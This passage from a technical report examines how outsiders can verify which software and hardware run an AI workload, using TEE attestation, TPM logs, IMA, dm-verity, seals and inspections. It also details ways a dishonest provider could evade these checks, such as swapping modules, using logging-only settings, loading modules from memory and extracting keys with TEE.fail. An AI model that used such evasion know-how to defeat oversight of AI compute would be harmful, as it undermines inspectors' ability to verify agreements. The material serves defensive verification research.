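The next table applies the formula with the toy hash used earlier for logs, which is the remainder after division by 97. The register starts at 00, and each measurement has two digits. The approved NVIDIA module has a measurement of 58, and the modified one has a measurement of 71.

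| Software and its measurement | With the approved module | With the modified module |
|---|---|---|
| Boot loader, 21 | 0021 gives 21 | 0021 gives 21 |
| Linux kernel, 46 | 2146 gives 12 | 2146 gives 12 |
| NVIDIA module, 58 or 71 | 1258 gives 94 | 1271 gives 10 |
| J's measuring program, 33 | 9433 gives 24 | 1033 gives 63 |

The outsider expects 24, but the quote contains 63. The provider also has to send a log of the four measurements. If the log lists 58 for the module, the outsider recalculates 24, which does not match the signed 63. If it lists 71, the recalculation gives 63 and matches the quote, but 71 is not the hash of an approved module.

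The provider could try to modify the kernel so that it loads the module with hash 71 but records 58. That would change the kernel's own measurement, which should be 46. This check works only if the kernel measures the module before running it. Otherwise, the module could record a false hash of itself.

AMD's SEV-SNP also hashes the guest's initial contents but has no registers of this kind. When the host starts a Linux kernel directly and sets `kernel-hashes=on`, QEMU places a table of three hashes in the guest's memory for the CPU to measure. The hashes cover the kernel, the command line (the kernel's start-up settings) and the initial file system (the small set of files the kernel uses before it opens the main disk). Without that setting, QEMU omits the table, which changes the measurement. An outsider would notice the change if they had calculated the expected value from the approved files,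 but not if they had copied it from the provider's running guest.

An AMD server can record measurements of later boot stages in a virtual Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a program that imitates a security chip and updates its registers with the same formula. AMD's report covers the hardware and firmware, and the virtual TPM covers the boot loader and kernel. Google Cloud manages the virtual TPM in its guests, so a tenant who suspects Google Cloud of changing the kernel would be relying on the company's own software for evidence.

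The hashes also depend on the CPU's firmware. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the company's audit of a system that runs AI on private messages, using SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. WhatsApp's client had accepted whatever patch level the AMD firmware reported for itself, so an attacker who had taken over an old, vulnerable version could have reported that it was up to date. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, now checks the patch level against a certificate that AMD signs.

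### Modules on the disk

A launch measurement that covers the kernel, command line and initial file system usually leaves out the main disk. If the NVIDIA module is on that disk, the provider can replace the module without changing the measurement. The same applies to anything else the guest reads later. In WhatsApp's system, the guest loaded a settings file after the CPU had taken its measurement, and an insider could have used that file to load malicious code while attestation still passed. Meta now restricts what the file may contain.

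One solution is to move the module into the initial file system. Red Hat does this in OpenShift, its software for running containers, which comes with an initial file system that already contains the NVIDIA driver. A tool called veritas calculates the expected CPU measurements from the software version, the kernel command line and other settings. Red Hat's demonstration uses a command-line setting that the company warns against in production because it can make the workload vulnerable. Since veritas takes the command line as an input, a guest with this setting can still match the expected values. The outsider therefore has to check which settings went into the calculation as well as whether the measurements match.

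In Red Hat's sample result, the CPU section has the status "affirming". Its rating for programs is 4, within the affirmed range of 2 to 31. Its rating for the file system is 0, so that status does not cover files on the disk.

The other solution is to protect the disk with dm-verity, a Linux feature that checks a read-only disk against a tree of hashes. The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* gives an example with 32,768 blocks of 4,096 bytes, or 128 mebibytes in all. A hash of 32 bytes represents each block, so 128 hashes fit in one block:

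1. The hashes of the 32,768 data blocks fill 256 hash blocks.
2. The hashes of those 256 blocks fill two more.
3. The hashes of those two go into a single root block.
4. The hash of the root block, together with a fixed value called a salt, is the root hash.

Changing one byte of the NVIDIA module changes the hash of its block and a hash at every level of the hash tree, up to the root. When Linux reads the changed block, the hashes no longer match and the read fails. The tree takes up 259 blocks, or 0.8% of the size of the data.

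The root hash has no protection of its own. If it is on the kernel command line and the CPU measures the command line, the quote indirectly covers every file on the disk. But dm-verity doesn't check files stored elsewhere, so someone with administrator rights in the guest could download a modified module into memory or onto a second disk and load it. The outsider therefore also needs enforced module signatures, or a guest in which nobody can run such commands.

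### Recording each module as it loads

Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can hash files as the guest uses them. It adds each hash to a log and extends a TPM register, usually register 10. According to the IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts*, the log's first entry is a hash of registers 0 to 9, which connects the log to the measurements taken at start-up. The TPM signs the register, and an outsider can replay the log as in the toy example. IMA identifies a file by its hash, and the file name in the log is only a hint.

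The IMA documentation's *IMA Policy* describes a standard set of rules, called "tcb", under which Linux measures every kernel module and piece of firmware it loads. Unlike a launch measurement, this would also record a module that the provider loaded halfway through J. Suppose the register holds 24 at 02:00 and the provider loads the modified module at 02:10. The register changes to 46, because 2471 gives 46, and reloading the approved module at 05:50 would not bring back 24. Restarting the guest would reset the register, but it would also erase the private key in the guest's memory that signs J's answers.

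IMA can miss a modified kernel module. Linux can load a module from a file or from a copy already in memory, and the IMA documentation's *Policy Syntax* explains that IMA measures only modules loaded from files. An administrator could therefore read the modified module into memory and load it from there without creating a module entry in the log. The documentation calls building Linux without module signing the better choice, because the system then loads modules as files. This seems worse for an outsider, because it lets any module load, whereas enforced signatures would require even a module that avoids the log to have a valid signature.

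Measuring a file never blocks it. A separate IMA function, appraisal, compares the file with an approved hash or signature and can stop it from loading. Red Hat's *Enhancing security with the kernel integrity subsystem* makes the same distinction: measurement is for remote attestation, and appraisal is for the local machine.

### Who can turn the checks off

The table sets out what each mechanism hashes or restricts and who controls it.

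| Mechanism | What it covers | When it acts | Who signs | Who can turn it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module signing | The whole module file | At loading | Anyone whose key the kernel trusts | Whoever builds the kernel and, unless it always enforces signatures, sets its command line |
| Secure Boot | The boot loader and kernel | At start-up | Usually the Linux distribution | Whoever configures the virtual machine |
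| Lockdown | Access to the running kernel (it hashes nothing) | While Linux runs | Nobody | Whoever builds the kernel or sets its command line |
| IMA measurement | Files that the rules select | When the guest uses them | The TPM | Whoever sets the rules |
| IMA appraisal | Files that the rules select | When the guest uses them | Whoever approved the file | Whoever sets the rules or, on some kernels, the command line |
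| dm-verity | Every block on one disk | At each read | Optionally, whoever approved the root hash | Whoever sets up the disk |
| TDX | The guest's initial contents and later additions | At launch and while running | Intel's Quoting Enclave | The host, by starting an ordinary guest |
| SEV-SNP | The guest's initial contents | At launch | AMD's security processor | The host, by starting an ordinary guest |

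A host that starts an ordinary guest cannot obtain a genuine CPU quote for it, so the outsider would notice. The other mechanisms can be off without any obvious sign. For example, some kernels accept the setting `ima_appraise=log`, which records a failed appraisal but lets the file load, and dm-verity has a similar option, `ignore_corruption`. The outsider has to check the measured kernel, command line or initial file system for these settings. If a company says it enforces module signatures, the outsider has no evidence of this until they can match the company's kernel to the quote.

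### Modules without a published hash

Even with a complete log, the outsider needs to know which hash the NVIDIA module should have. NVIDIA publishes the module's source code, and many users compile it themselves for their own version of Linux. Different compilers, kernel versions and build settings can produce different files from the same source. Linux also attaches the module's signature to the end of the file, so two companies could compile identical code, sign it with their own keys and get different hashes. NVIDIA therefore cannot publish a single reference hash for the module the way it does for GPU firmware.

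If J's guest uses a module that the Linux distribution compiled and signed, the outsider can obtain the same package and hash it. If the company compiled the module itself, the outsider could ask for the source and build instructions and try to reproduce the file exactly. Signing keys also make this difficult. Weißschuh (2026), in *[PATCH v5 00/14] module* points out that a build that generates a new key each time cannot be reproduced, and that other people cannot repeat a build that uses a fixed key because they do not have the key.

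Weißschuh proposes replacing the signatures with a hash tree of all the modules built together with the kernel, and storing the tree's root in the kernel. An outsider could then rebuild everything without a private key, and the kernel's hash would cover those modules too. The May 2026 version was still a proposal, though Weißschuh reports interest from Debian, SUSE and several other Linux projects. NVIDIA's module normally comes separately from the kernel, so it would not be in the tree unless somebody included it in the same build.

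Reproducing the whole guest image is even harder. Trail of Bits found that Meta had made progress on letting outside researchers rebuild its guest images, but that full reproducibility was still difficult.

### After the module has loaded

Like the GPU's firmware measurements, a module's hash describes the code only as it was when loaded. If someone changed the code in memory later, a new quote would still contain the old hash. Lockdown blocks the usual ways of making such changes, but it cannot stop an attacker who uses a bug in the kernel or the NVIDIA module to write to kernel memory.

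The host may also be able to attack the guest through ACPI tables, which the guest reads at startup to learn what hardware it has and how to use it. In WhatsApp's system, the CPU did not measure these tables. Trail of Bits found that a malicious hypervisor could use them to describe fake devices, and the guest would then give those devices access to protected memory. Lockdown prevents an administrator inside the guest from replacing the tables, but it does not prevent the host from supplying false ones. Meta fixed this with a boot loader that verifies the tables, so tampering with them now changes the measurement.

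Linux has a few checks that continue after start-up, but they do not cover the module's code in memory:

- dm-verity normally checks a block every time the guest reads it from the disk. Linux copies the module into memory when it loads it and does not need to read it from the disk again.
- IMA can record changes to some security settings in kernel memory, such as access rules and the state of dm-verity. The documented list does not include module code.
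- IMA can record further modules as they load, which reveals a replacement but not a change to a module already in memory.

These checks take processor time, though the documentation does not give figures. For machines short of memory or processing power, dm-verity has an option to check each data block only the first time the guest reads it. With this option on, dm-verity detects changes made while the disk was offline but can miss changes made while the guest is running. A provider who controls the storage could exploit this, so an outsider should want the option off. IMA's built-in rules can record far more than an outsider needs, including an event each time the system opens a log file. Lockdown is mostly an inconvenience, because it blocks some debugging tools and unencrypted hibernation.

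## Whether the proof survives an owner with physical access

A confidential virtual machine keeps the host's administrators out of a guest's memory, but the server's owner can also open the case and attach equipment. How much this matters depends on whom the verifier suspects. A tenant who rents from a large cloud company can reasonably rely on the building's security. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of access control at Google's data centres. A thief would have to get past all of these, and an insider would probably need colleagues to keep quiet. But a government checking an AI company that owns its data centre can't rely on the guards in the same way, because they work for the company being checked.

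Physical measurements have the same problem. A current probe on U's cable is also inside the owner's building, where the owner could replace it or feed it a false signal. Using probes instead of signed reports therefore still requires a way to protect equipment on someone else's premises.

### What the TEE.fail researchers achieved

TEE.fail is the attack that let a borrowed GPU report pass on Phala's dstack toolkit. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. At the old price, the attack made sense mainly for well-funded groups. Now a commercial provider who wants to pass off cheaper GPUs could afford it, since an H100 costs $30,000. According to Ritual's review, the attack takes about 15 minutes. The owner keeps the key afterwards, so an inspector who arrives a month later could find an ordinary server.

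On Intel servers, the researchers extracted attestation keys from CPUs with the status "UpToDate", the best that Intel's checks can return. Such a key let them sign a CPU quote for software that no protected machine had run. Requiring the latest security updates would not have exposed these forgeries, though it helps against other flaws. Intel has indicated that no update can fix the CPUs now in use, and Chuang and colleagues expect the attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

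On AMD's Zen 5 servers, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, despite a new protection, Ciphertext Hiding. These were the program's own keys, not the key AMD's security processor uses to sign attestation reports. Losing such a key could still be serious for J, because the guest signs J's answers with a private key kept in the same kind of protected memory. A provider who copied that key could sign another model's answers, and the signed answers would match a genuine CPU quote.

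None of these keys came from a GPU. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* quotes the researchers as saying that their attack "also breaks GPU attestation", because NVIDIA's system relies on confidential virtual machines as its trust anchor. The table shows how much would depend on each key.

| Key in the owner's hands | What the owner could forge | What the outsider could still accept |
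|---|---|---|
| A CPU's attestation key | A quote for any guest software, in that CPU's name | U is genuine and signed a report on its firmware |
| The private key of J's guest | Answers that appear to come from J | The approved software started in the guest, and U's report is genuine |
| U's attestation key | A report with any firmware measurements, in U's name | Whatever inspectors and physical measurements can show |

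The TEE.fail results concern CPUs, so they do not show how hard it would be to extract a key from an H100. Baker and colleagues give general reasons for caution. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly defeated the hardware security of leading companies, and secure boot has failed at companies including NVIDIA. Baker and colleagues also note that NVIDIA's GPUs have no part of the chip reserved for security alone. Experts they interviewed considered such a part easier to protect.

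### What the makers exclude

Intel replied on 28 October 2025 that the research did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. Its notice covers fourth and fifth generation Xeon Scalable processors and the newer Xeon 6. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), published the same day, AMD gives the same reason for not planning a fix. NVIDIA also lists physical attacks among the threats its protections do not cover.

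The CPU makers exclude only physical attacks that tamper with a running server from their threat models. As *Proof of Cloud* explains, memory encryption protects against someone who removes memory modules and reads them later.

Chuang and colleagues answer that many people use this technology so that they do not have to trust the operator. They showed, for example, that a dishonest operator of BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, could extract its secrets and profit by trading ahead of users without being detected. In the case of Secret, a blockchain network that promises to keep its users' data private, they used a key taken from one computer to obtain the master key for the whole network.

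The makers' position is consistent with what they promised, and it suits a tenant who trusts a cloud company's guards but not all of its administrators. It doesn't help an inspector, whose main concern is an owner who tampers with the server. A valid CPU quote and U's report support the claim about J only if nobody has tampered with the server, and neither document contains evidence that nobody has.

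### Accepting only listed CPUs

An outsider can refuse quotes from any CPU that is not on a list of machines in secure places. Each quote identifies one physical CPU platform, and a stolen key can sign quotes only for the CPU it came from. The owner of an unlisted server therefore could not pass it off as a listed machine without getting access to one.

The Proof of Cloud alliance, a group of companies that shares its name with the paper, sends witnesses to compile the list. zkVerify (2025), a member, reports that the first ceremony covered five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb. The alliance also plans cryptographic checks and continuous monitoring, but Ritual's review found only the human witnesses in operation, and they cannot easily visit every CPU. Phala says customers can now check that their work runs only on listed CPUs in verified data centres. According to the review,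 every network that published a response to the attacks either already restricted who could join or began to do so.

Google keeps a public registry of its own hosts. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* describes a tool that takes the platform identifier from a quote and looks it up there. The record gives the host's zone and the date Google last provisioned its attestation certificates. The tool also checks a hash in the quote that identifies a specific virtual machine. Flashbots, a company that builds software for Ethereum, has adopted the check so that its users can distinguish a Google data centre from "potentially someone's basement". The registry record is better evidence than a location that an operator enters in Fleet Intelligence, because it comes from the building's owner and not from the tenant running the service. But the check works only for Google's machines, and the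 date may be months old.

Intel has proposed a format that any hosting company could use to show who owns a platform. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, a draft by Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), defines an endorsement as a signed statement that a platform belongs to a named owner. *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post by Benny_Intel on Intel's forum, announces the first version of a tool for producing these statements. The draft advises issuers to keep them valid for only a short time, but the tool's default is five years.

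*Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) points out that a dishonest data centre operator could move an endorsed server elsewhere. The server would keep producing acceptable evidence until the endorsement expired or somebody updated the inventory. With the default setting, that could take almost five years.

A list also gives no protection if the owner extracted a CPU's key before the CPU was added. According to the review, a factory reset gives an Intel platform a new identifier, and quotes forged under the old identifier no longer match a current endorsement. An inspector should therefore watch the reset before adding the machine, and make sure nobody can open it afterwards.

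A reader of the review objected that its advice amounts to trusting Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The review's author replied that the technology fails when an attacker holds the machine, and that these companies' buildings keep attackers away from the machines. The author conceded that a government can secretly compel a cloud company in its territory to cooperate. A state checking a rival would have little reason to accept the signature of a cloud company under the rival's control.

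### Data Center Execution Assurance

A list identifies the CPU but not the software underneath the guest. *Proof of Cloud*, first posted in October 2025, presents a protocol called Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) that covers both. The cloud provider issues a certificate for the key of a physical TPM in the server, vouching that this security chip is in one of its data centres. In the stronger version of the protocol, someone other than the cloud provider runs the host software, and the outsider does not trust that software. It works as follows:

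1. As the server starts, the TPM records hashes of its firmware and host system. An Intel feature called Trusted Execution Technology adds the hypervisor and the program that provides the guest's virtual TPM, using registers 17 and 18.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those two registers hold the approved values. The physical TPM signs a hash of the public half of this key.
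3. The guest puts a hash of the same public key into its CPU quote.
4. The outsider sends a nonce and receives the CPU quote and a signed report from the virtual TPM. The outsider checks both signatures and both nonces, and follows the physical TPM's certificate back to the cloud provider.
5. The outsider compares the key that signed the virtual TPM's report with the hash in the CPU quote, and checks that the two documents agree about how the guest started.

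Suppose the guest runs on machine A in a garage, and A forwards its TPM requests to machine B in a Google data centre. If someone alters B's host software to answer A's requests, registers 17 and 18 change and the signing key stops working. The start-up hashes alone would not expose the relay, because two servers with the same software produce the same hashes. The TPM's certificate and the CPU's hardware identifier distinguish one machine from another.

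In a simpler version, the cloud provider runs the hypervisor and the virtual TPM itself. The outsider must then trust the provider to run them honestly, because no hardware check forces it to.

### The formal claim and the measured cost

*Proof of Cloud* includes a proof that an attacker who controls the host's software cannot make DCEA distinguishable to an observer from an imaginary machine that always reports truthfully whether it is in the cloud. This means that if the outsider accepts the evidence, the guest and the virtual TPM's report came from the same physical server.

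The theorem assumes that the attacker has no physical access and cannot forge hardware signatures, so it does not cover someone who has extracted a key from a CPU in a garage. That person could rent a Google server, forge a CPU quote containing the hash of a key on that server, and obtain the matching TPM report from it. The forged quote would still carry the garage CPU's identifier, so an outsider should combine DCEA with a list of the provider's CPUs.

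The researchers measured each part of the process 500 times. A report from a virtual TPM took about 0.3 seconds, a CPU quote on Google Cloud took 0.05 seconds, and the comparison took 0.2 seconds. The paper gives the total as roughly 0.6 seconds. On the researchers' own server, a CPU quote took 1.1 seconds, and a report from a physical TPM took 0.55 seconds, so other installations could be slower. At 0.6 seconds each, checks on J every ten minutes would take about 15 seconds in total.

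Availability is a bigger obstacle than speed. Of the five cloud companies the researchers surveyed, only Google offered the hardware for both versions. The protocol also needs registers that AMD's SEV-SNP lacks. DCEA ties the guest only to a server, so the outsider still needs separate evidence that the guest was using U.

To rely on this evidence, the outsider has to trust the cloud provider to protect its servers and issue honest certificates. *Proof of Cloud* argues that a provider would lose more in reputation and future business than it could gain by attacking its own machines. This is plausible for a company with thousands of customers and no interest in J, but not for an AI company that owns the data centre and would be certifying itself. For hardware on an owner's premises, the paper suggests a trusted outside authority could issue the certificates, relying on tamper-evident enclosures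 and records of intrusions.

### Inspections, seals and enclosures

A tamper-evident seal leaves a visible mark, which the owner cannot easily hide, if someone opens the server, though it does not prevent the opening. If inspectors seal U's server in March and find the seal intact in June, they have evidence that nobody opened it in between, including during the four hours of J, which U's signed reports cannot cover. The seal has to cover the CPU and its memory as well as the GPU, because TEE.fail broke the link to the GPU without compromising the GPU's key.

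Large data centres have too many servers for inspectors to examine every seal. Baker and colleagues propose routine inspection of a random sample of the tamper-evident enclosures around monitoring devices, and inspectors could do the same for servers. If there are N servers, the owner has opened k of them and the inspectors examine n, the chance of finding at least one broken seal is

`P = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)`

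where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The table applies this to the 1,250 servers of a 10,000-GPU training run, with 100 inspected and every broken seal recognised.

| Servers the owner has opened | Chance that inspectors find at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 10 | 57% |
| 25 | 88% |
| 50 | 99% |

Sampling therefore works much better for a large training run than for J. If the inspectors have a list of all 1,250 CPUs, the owner has to open a server for each CPU whose quotes it wants to forge, because each CPU has a separate key. To forge the evidence for J, the owner has to open only one server. Inspectors who care about J should examine U's server itself.

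Seals also get in the way of repairs, since technicians have to open servers to replace failed parts. Cameras could record these repairs, and Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident ones that inspectors check on site, like those the International Atomic Energy Agency uses. They also suggest checking the building for hidden rooms during construction and tracking random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. The owner may fear that inspectors will spy, so the owner's staff would accompany them, as in nuclear inspections. Physical tampering also takes people, any of whom could report it.

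*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) accepts that inspections, video and seals would help, but says inspections can be only so thorough. It prefers hardware that prevents tampering. Petrie and colleagues propose a flexHEG enclosure that erases its keys if someone opens it, and that could also blow tiny fuses to disable the AI chip permanently. The tamper detector is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can set it off remotely. An owner who broke in would find no key to steal, provided the detector worked against a state's laboratories.

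*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that tamper-proof chips would take one to five years and that a secure identity for each chip would take one to three years. In April 2026, Ansari still judged that workload attestation on AI chips needed more research before governments could rely on it. Seals and visits need less new technology, so inspectors could begin with them while engineers develop the enclosures.

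*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting devices on every data cable into and out of a cluster to hash all the traffic. An auditor could later demand the data behind any hash and have a separate facility check it for compliance. The design does not rely on the owner's chips or require a processor that both sides trust. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Inspectors would still have to make sure that no cable bypassed the devices, and the hashes could not show which GPU inside the cluster had done the work.
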